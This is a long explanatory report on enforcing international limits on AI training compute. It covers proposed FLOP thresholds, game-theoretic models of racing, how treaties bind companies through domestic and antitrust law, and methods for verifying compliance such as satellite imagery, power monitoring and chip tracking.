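# Enforcing International Limits on AI Training Runs When Not Everyone Takes Part

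## What limits on training runs ask of states and developers

Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a computation in which chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. The most capable models have generally come from the largest runs, and since 2023 a number of researchers and campaigners have proposed that states agree on a maximum size. They worry mainly that developers could lose control of systems far more capable than people, though some also cite misuse and war. A state that accepted such a limit would have to keep its own projects within it and stop every company on its territory from exceeding it.

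No agreement limiting training runs is in force as of early December 2026. That autumn, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and on a principle that humans stay involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

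### Compute, and why proposals limit it

Compute is the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply for AI. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that it uses. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and some proposals limit both run size and speed. The Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s. Ten thousand H100s running at half that speed would take a little over two days to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than six years to perform 10^27.

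*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides detailed legal definitions. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which covers both the long first run on raw data (pre-training) and later fine-tuning. If the definition covered only pre-training, a developer could keep improving a finished model outside the limits. The draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, meaning any training after the first run, and applies the same limit to further training of models that predate the agreement. It counts operations either as half-precision equivalents or in the number format actually used,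 whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

There are two reasons to limit compute even though the danger lies in what a model can do. First, more training compute tends to go with more capability, so a compute threshold (the number of FLOP above which a run needs permission or is illegal) works as a first filter. Second, compute is easier to measure and control than the alternatives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of earlier proposals, cites the argument that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, suppliers can withhold it, and inspectors can count it. By contrast, the quality of training data has no standard measure, a model's architecture is hard to put into a number, and capabilities are hard to predict before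 a run. The chips also come through a very narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22 FLOP a little over four years from now. This is why their draft restricts research on AI algorithms as well as large runs, though they call that restriction controversial. While the compute needed for a given capability falls, the compute used to train the largest systems has doubled about every six months, according to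 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A threshold that covered only a few exceptional models when legislators chose it therefore soon covers many ordinary ones.

### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open. The other four are the MIRI draft, the "pause button" proposal of Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all in their 2025 versions.

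| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
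| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited training some models that were already on the market in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A ban at 10^27 would have allowed both, though Miotti's and Aguirre's plans would require a licence for any training run more than two or three times as large.

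The MIRI draft defends its low threshold by arguing that nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear, and that setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A lower threshold makes inspection harder because more actors are able to break the rule and, as Koopmanschap and Barten stress, inspectors have to look for smaller buildings. To address this, the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at half their rated speed would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about two weeks to pass 10^22, so the rule is much better at preventing forbidden runs than at catching runs that merely needed approval.

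Older proposals range just as widely. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 FLOP, in a 2023 treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Miotti has since co-written a plan with a ban at 10^27, which suggests how much these figures depend on judgement, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses. Existing law is a poor guide because its thresholds serve other purposes. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to mark models that carry "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26, but neither forbade any run. Both also relied on developers to report their own compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical check on those reports in the EU, the United States or Britain.

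An international ban could not rely on self-reporting, so states and developers would have to do much more than observe the ban itself. *The Closing Window* (2026), following the MIRI draft, sets out a version in which states also track the production of AI chips so that new ones go only to monitored data centres, install monitoring on the hardware, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and open all of this to international verification. Developers would seek approval for medium-sized runs and, under the MIRI draft, use only techniques from an approved list. The MIRI draft acknowledges that its plan gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets.

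### Staying out, cheating, and being unable to tell

People who doubt that a limit on training runs could work often say that "others will not stop". This objection can refer to three different situations, which call for different remedies.

A state that never joins a treaty breaks no rule, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, but it can still defeat the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft's tools against states that don't join start with export controls on chips.

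A country may also join and then cheat, by training in secret or by letting a company do so. This is a failure of compliance, and the MIRI paper lists covert state-backed projects inside the coalition separately from the threat posed by countries outside it. Deterring cheating requires a fair chance of detection and a serious penalty.

Finally, there may be a problem of observability, in which every party keeps the rule but none can see that the others do. Scher and colleagues expect this problem to arise over chips, with China and the United States each assuming that the other is hiding some, and they think the suspicion could bring down the agreement. An honest government would have trouble dispelling it. Of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would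 remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Harsher penalties don't help a government in this position, which needs a way to show that it isn't breaking the rule.

### The choice between restraint and advance

The harm each of these failures does depends on what the states want. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint (staying under the threshold) and advance (training beyond it). The payoffs are invented, and only their relative size matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

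| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A advances** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by advancing. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if B advances. B faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 from mutual restraint.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security in the AI race as its own AI capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. The formula has no term for a disaster that would strike both sides, because the paper assumes that governments put relative power ahead of safety.

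*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma on this point. It argues that building superintelligence might start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or disrupt the builder's own political order, and that these dangers are large enough for both the United States and China to prefer that neither build it. Subtracting 2 points from both states in every cell where at least one of them advances shows how such a danger changes the table, assuming that a loss of control would not stay within one country.

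| Assurance game | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **A advances** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now A does better to restrain if B restrains (2 against 1) and to advance if B advances (−1 against −2). This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual advance are both stable, so distrust alone can lead both states to advance, which is worse for both. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

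How confident A must be that B will restrain depends on the size of the shared harm, c. Advancing gives A one extra point whatever B does. It causes the harm only if B would have restrained, since otherwise the harm happens anyway. If p is the probability that B restrains, A should restrain when p × c is greater than 1. With a harm of 2, as in the table, p must be above 0.5. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. That makes p equal to 0.8, so the United States should restrain if the harm is above 1.25. If the harm is 1 or less, A should advance even if it is certain that B will restrain, and the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

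This arithmetic assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it added more than a point, A would do better to hold back even while B raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes a similar approach to the whole debate, looking for the levels of cost at which racing or pausing serves a state's own interest.

In a less hopeful case, which game theorists call Deadlock, each side prefers mutual advance to mutual restraint, so neither has a reason to make an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game that has this structure in a single round, where two players who both develop unsafely get 2 points each and two who both develop safely get 1 each. Over the full race, however, unsafe players run a growing risk of losing everything. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can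 expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Always choosing safety therefore gives both players a higher expected score once the risk exceeds about 13%.

Which of these games two governments are in depends on how dangerous they believe a very large run to be. Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government that sees little danger will keep advancing even if it is assured that its rival has stopped, unless the penalty outweighs the gain. One that already fears the race mostly needs good evidence that others are holding back. Frontier developers, the companies and state projects able to train models at or near the most capable level, face the same choice among themselves, except that they are subject to governments.

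### Enforcement without a world government

No authority above states can enforce limits on them, and the MIRI draft does not create one. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, acts only by consensus, and lets each member veto the technical body's decisions, so it could not order either country to shut down a run. The draft relies instead on measures states can take against one another, from diplomacy and sanctions up to disrupting a project.

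The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make participation and compliance self-enforcing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same test to an agreement to pause AI development. An agreement is enforceable in this sense if a state does better by complying when it expects the others to notice and respond to a breach. States also need a reason to join. Heavy penalties for cheating encourage compliance but can discourage states from joining, unless staying outside also puts them at a disadvantage.

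Enforcement therefore requires a response to violations as well as a way to detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether inspectors could find a violation and expressly leave open what should follow. The timing of a response matters as much as its severity. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, parties are tempted to make a secret advance that benefits them later, and a response that comes after they have benefited deters nobody. Such an advance, by a party that others believe to be complying, is usually called breakout, and the response window is the time in which others can still detect and answer it. Scher and colleagues chose to leave existing chips in operation so that people could keep using today's AI, and they acknowledge the objection that this makes breakout too quick. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that supply them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

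## How a treaty between states comes to bind a company

A treaty limiting training runs would bind governments, but companies carry out most of these runs. The limits would apply to companies through domestic law. After a state consents to the treaty, its legislature turns the commitment into law, a regulator decides which runs may go ahead, and courts or agencies punish companies that train without permission.

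Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to conduct training runs above the thresholds itself, and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The word "entity" is broad enough to cover a company, a university or a public laboratory, but only the state makes the promise. If a company exceeded the limit with its government's knowledge, the government would breach the treaty, but the company would have done nothing illegal unless domestic law also prohibited the run.

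### A state has to consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on the general rules for treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that hasn't joined it unless that state consents. For obligations, Article 35 requires the consent to be express and in writing. Similarly, two firms can't sign a contract that puts a third in debt. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they didn't violate it by acquiring nuclear weapons.

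The same rule protects the existing rights of non-parties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an earlier version of the MIRI draft. It allows parties to sabotage or even attack a project aimed at superintelligence, including one in a non-party state, and under it the parties agree not to treat this as aggression. They can give up their own right to object, but not a non-party's. The draft therefore has to rely on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter for action against non-parties.

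A government can also consent without joining the treaty. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every UN member, because they all accepted that power when they joined. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to private groups. Any of the five permanent members could veto a similar resolution on AI.

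Signing a major treaty usually isn't enough to bind a state. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty has never come into force, because 44 named states, including the United States, must ratify it first. A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement instead, but would still need a statute, new or existing, to punish a company.

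### Turning the promise into law

Ratification binds a state to other states, but the treaty's effect on companies depends on the country's constitution. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, whereas in Britain a treaty doesn't change domestic law until Parliament legislates. The United States lies in between. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the country internationally without being law that American courts will enforce. A limit on training runs would almost certainly need an act of Congress, since lawyers generally accept that a treaty can't create a crime by itself.

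Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to people and companies in the United States, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol's ban on substances that damage the ozone layer. The chemical weapons law passed in October 1998, about eighteen months after the United States ratified the treaty in April 1997. The MIRI draft gives parties 120 days to move every chip cluster above its size limit into a monitored facility. If Congress took that long again, the deadline would pass more than a year before American companies were legally required to meet it. A government can avoid this gap by passing the statute before it ratifies the treaty, as Britain usually does.

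Until a state passes a statute implementing the treaty, it may be in breach while its companies remain free to carry out the training runs the treaty restricts. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention prevents a government from using its own law as an excuse, so it cannot defend itself against other parties by saying that its parliament has not acted. But the article does not give those parties a case against the company.

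Courts may read a statute more narrowly than the treaty it implements, even if it copies the treaty word for word. The 1998 chemical weapons law repeated the treaty's broad definition of a chemical weapon, and prosecutors used it against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime. An AI statute would raise harder questions of scope, such as whether several smaller runs that feed into one model count as a single run.

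### Licences, inspectors and penalties

Under the MIRI draft, a state must submit all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute before a medium-sized run starts. American and Chinese inspectors then have to approve the run in writing at the training facility, and either country can refuse. A French company would need approval from both countries as well as any licence France required. French law would have to make the foreign approvals a condition of training. Otherwise, a company that trained without them would not be breaking French law. Domestic law would also have to require companies to comply if the treaty's technical body ordered a pause partway through a run, because the order alone would not bind them.

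A regulator with too few staff can weaken the system even if the law doesn't change. The effect depends on what happens when the regulator fails to answer. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a training run is approved if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. An overloaded agency could therefore approve runs by missing the deadline. The later draft requires written approval, so a staff shortage would delay lawful runs instead.

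Penalties could differ widely between countries. The earlier draft requires each party to give a domestic agency the power to punish banned AI research, with penalties proportionate to the offence and strong enough to deter it, and to change its statutes where necessary. Its article on training runs requires each state to prohibit oversized runs but leaves the penalty to the state. A country that wanted to keep its developers happy could set a small fine, which a well-funded company might treat as a cost of training. Other governments could argue that such a country was still "permitting" the runs, but they would have to raise that with its government.

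### Military projects and moves abroad

The MIRI draft contains no general exemption for the armed forces, and its first promise covers the state's own training runs, whatever their purpose. Domestic AI laws often do exempt military uses. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence. If a legislature copied such an exclusion into its statute on training runs, a contractor could train a model the treaty forbids for the defence ministry without breaking domestic law, but the state would be violating the treaty. Other countries would also find military training runs the hardest to inspect.

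A developer could also avoid the limit by moving to a non-party state or, more simply, by keeping its engineers at home and renting chips in one. A thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks, so the host state would not need an enormous data centre.

The wording "any entity within its jurisdiction" helps because it applies to whoever conducts the run rather than to the place where the chips are. A company based in a party state would plausibly remain covered when it trained on rented chips overseas. The MIRI draft also refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond territory, but its list of definitions does not include the word. A foreign subsidiary is harder to cover because it is legally a separate company with the nationality of the country where it is registered. The Chemical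 Weapons Convention requires parties to apply their criminal law to their own nationals anywhere in the world, but this duty covers only individuals. An AI treaty could close the gap by requiring parties to prohibit their companies from owning, funding or supplying an offshore project.

The drafts also include rules meant to keep a company from taking its chips to a non-party state. Under the later draft, the technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, with at least 14 days' notice, and non-parties may not have hardware capable of dangerous training. The If Anyone Builds It version also makes it hard for a member to become a haven, because a party must give a year's notice before withdrawing and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that year. These rules would do little about chips that were already in a non-party state when the treaty began.

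### When foreign rivals cheat

Suppose a federal statute requires an American developer to stay under the limit, and the developer learns that a Chinese competitor is secretly training above it. The developer still can't lawfully respond with its own run above the limit, because its duty comes from the statute, unless Congress made that duty conditional on foreign compliance.

Only governments have the right to respond to a breach of the treaty, and in some circumstances they may suspend it. In *Charlton v. Kelly* (1913), Porter Charlton, an American wanted in Italy for murder, argued that Italy had already broken its extradition treaty with the United States by refusing to hand over its own citizens. The Supreme Court held that a breach would at most allow the United States to end the treaty. Because the government had chosen to keep it in force, Charlton had to be extradited. A company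 would be in an even weaker position under an AI statute, because the statute would remain law even if the government did suspend the treaty. To lift the limit, Congress would have to repeal the statute, or the executive would have to use a power that Congress had included in it.

A company can still lawfully give its government evidence of the cheating, lobby for suspension, or challenge the regulator's decision or the statute itself in court. It might also seek compensation if the state takes its property. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could bring chips into central facilities through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner.

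This separation makes restraint easier for each company, because it no longer has to guess what every competitor is doing. Its government has to guess instead, with help from intelligence agencies and diplomats. The legislature then has to decide how quickly the limit can be lifted. An automatic release would reassure companies that they won't be left behind, but would also give them a reason to find, or exaggerate, signs of foreign cheating.

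### A pact among companies

Developers could try to skip all of this and agree among themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how this might work. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work too. They then study the capability and put safety measures in place, and resume work only when the models meet safety thresholds. The trigger is a capability rather than a number of FLOP, but a pact to stay under a compute threshold would raise much the same legal problem.

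The problem is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without hearing any justification, and these usually include agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to restrict output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

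His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), examines each of the four versions of the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Version | What leads developers to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because each developer decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | High, possibly illegal per se |
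| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with a shared auditor | More defensible, but still close to a joint restraint |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying it |

A shared auditor helps because the developers make no direct promises to one another and the auditor applies objective tests, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead thinks developers could argue for the rule of reason by analogy with sports leagues. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that teams must agree on some restrictions to have any contests to sell. The analogy is weak, because AI companies can sell models without a joint pause.

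Winning that argument might not be enough. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that judges might be more generous about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. He also points out that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a serious pact work are also evidence that competitors made an agreement.

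A pact is also weaker than a statute because it covers only the companies that sign it. Courts generally won't enforce a contract whose central promise is illegal, so if an agreement to pause were unlawful, the other signatories could do little in court against a developer that broke it.

### Developments since June 2026

Felstead published his analysis on 29 June 2026, and a lawsuit soon brought the issue to court. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in California within a week. They allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down and so reduced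 the value of paid subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation either. The case therefore concerns the border between the first two versions in the table, and whether Amodei's essay and the other three executives' approving replies amount to an agreement.

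Companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term, "moat-digging", implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned whether they were sincere in seeking both more regulation and an exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request "a ruse".

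Antitrust specialists mostly prefer a smaller step. In November, most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI safety work. Guidance would help with joint testing or sharing incident reports, which are already fairly low-risk. It would protect a pause less, because private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think, as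 the September case shows.

Existing legislation doesn't solve the problem either. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests a narrow amendment to cover pauses tied to a specific danger, limited in time and open to review.

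A legal requirement to stop would give companies much more protection. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to halt at specified capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. He calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The same reasoning applies to a compute threshold. The law would protect companies only for what it required, so a private agreement to stay well below the legal limit, or to extend a pause after the law had lifted it, would bring the antitrust risk back. Companies that coordinated a pause in the name of a treaty that Congress had not yet implemented would probably face the same risk.

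## What can be observed about other developers' training runs

A government that has banned its own companies from training above a threshold still has to find out whether foreign developers are doing so. A training run leaves evidence in the buildings, electricity, chips and staff it needs. The more the developer's country cooperates, the more of this evidence outsiders can see.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that declared data centres run only what their owners say they run and that nobody is operating undeclared ones. Anyone cheating would try to evade whichever check is weaker, so the overall chance of catching them is roughly the chance that the weaker check would catch them. Close monitoring of declared data centres is therefore of little use if hidden ones are easy to build.

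The table lists the main sources of evidence, roughly in order of the cooperation they need.

| Evidence | Who sees it | Use on a non-party | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Governments, and anyone who buys commercial images | Yes | In use |
| Electricity records | Utilities and their own government | Only with that country's help | Utilities use similar methods against power theft |
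| Intelligence | The agency that collects it | Yes | In use, with uncertain reach |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whoever receives the report | Mainly defectors | Could start quickly |
| Chip accounting | Manufacturers, export authorities, treaty bodies | Partly, through sellers' records | Patchy |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors and their governments | No | Could start quickly |
| Monitoring devices | Mostly automated checks that report a result | No | Designs and laboratory tests |

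Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully built, could be enough to verify compliance, and that several together would cover one another's weak points. The last three, which rely on people, could be available soonest. It will probably remain possible to circumvent the first three, which are technical, until researchers make much more progress.

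### How large a cluster a forbidden run needs

At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of their rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second each, 16 H100s together perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

Chips running at a combined 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second would need about five years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need three days.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that under an agreement like MIRI's, a training run longer than about two years would not be worth starting, because a later run with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. At today's faster rate of progress, he puts the maximum at about four and a half months. The rules target clusters because a lone 16-chip server can't exceed the training limit in any useful time. Inspectors can therefore ignore such servers and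 concentrate on sites with enough chips to exceed it.

Distributed training complicates this because developers can split a run among separate clusters that exchange their results only occasionally. Thirty 16-chip clusters could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in two months. The MIRI draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a site or a fast enough connection, and caps the memory of an unregistered cluster. Going by Parshall's figures, the memory cap seems to matter mostly for very large runs. It raises the number of 16-chip sites needed for 10^27 FLOP within two years from about 1,300 to about 34,000, but for 10^25 FLOP only from 13 to 15. *The Closing Window* suggests that if distributed training improves further, states could lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though it doubts that monitoring traffic would stop a competent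 adversary.

### Satellite images and electricity records

Satellites can observe both parties and non-parties to an agreement because they don't need a country's permission. Large data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and according to Koopmanschap and Barten it needs an array of cooling towers that would be unusual for an ordinary building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

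Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the compute threshold. Ten thousand H100s would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a developer that wanted to break the bans proposed by Miotti or Aguirre would need a site large enough for satellites to find, unless it hid the site well or split the run. Under MIRI's limit, a site too small for satellites to detect could finish a forbidden run within a week. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimates assume no deliberate concealment, and they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A photograph of a data centre also doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

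Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites, at least to the government of the country they are in. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip cluster and its cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less electricity at night than by day. Among measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had comparably flat usage, few enough for inspectors to visit.

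Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, concluding that even a 100-chip site's electricity use does not stand out from that of the many shops, telephone exchanges and cold stores that run around the clock. The two papers differ partly because Parshall assumes full access to trustworthy meter data and looks at the pattern of use as well as the amount. A case from British Columbia gives his view some support. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each of which he estimates drew about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

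That utility wanted to find the thieves, but a government running a secret project would control its own utility and could also generate power off the grid. So electricity records are much better for policing a state's own companies than for checking on another state. To monitor a non-party, outsiders would have to rely mainly on satellites, intelligence and what is known about its chip purchases.

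### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can follow purchases and hiring, intercept communications and recruit insiders. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference. He expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace. He judges that no existing method could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s. One study he cites found that about half of the innovations in two leading language models came from experiments that needed less hardware than this. But eight H100s would take ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a limit on training runs is much easier to verify than a ban on research.

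Intelligence can reveal that a project exists more easily than it can show what the project computes. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), a state can use intelligence to learn in broad terms what a rival is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and power, but even successful hacking is unlikely to give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in the rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues add that third parties have trouble verifying intelligence. If the United States accused China of a secret run, other members might have to decide which of the two to believe.

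Whistleblowers could supply the missing detail. Scher suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme as a model. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for informants and their families.

How well this would work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting it each year. With 200 insiders, the chance of at least one report in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With 20, it is 18%. The real figures could be much lower, because a state would presumably choose loyal people for a secret project and watch them closely. Inspectors can also question people who would never volunteer information, but only if the host country lets the inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention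 already allows such interviews at the facilities its inspectors visit.

### Counting chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They argue that distributed training could let many small sites act as one, whereas the chips all come through a supply chain with few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They expect that as the compute threshold falls, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones will cost more but remain workable, while finding hidden chips will become intractable. However, if every new chip went straight to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for old chips only once, when the agreement began.

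That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so most of the median is inferred smuggling that went undetected. Resale also limits how far sellers' records can be trusted for a non-party, because they show only where a chip went first.

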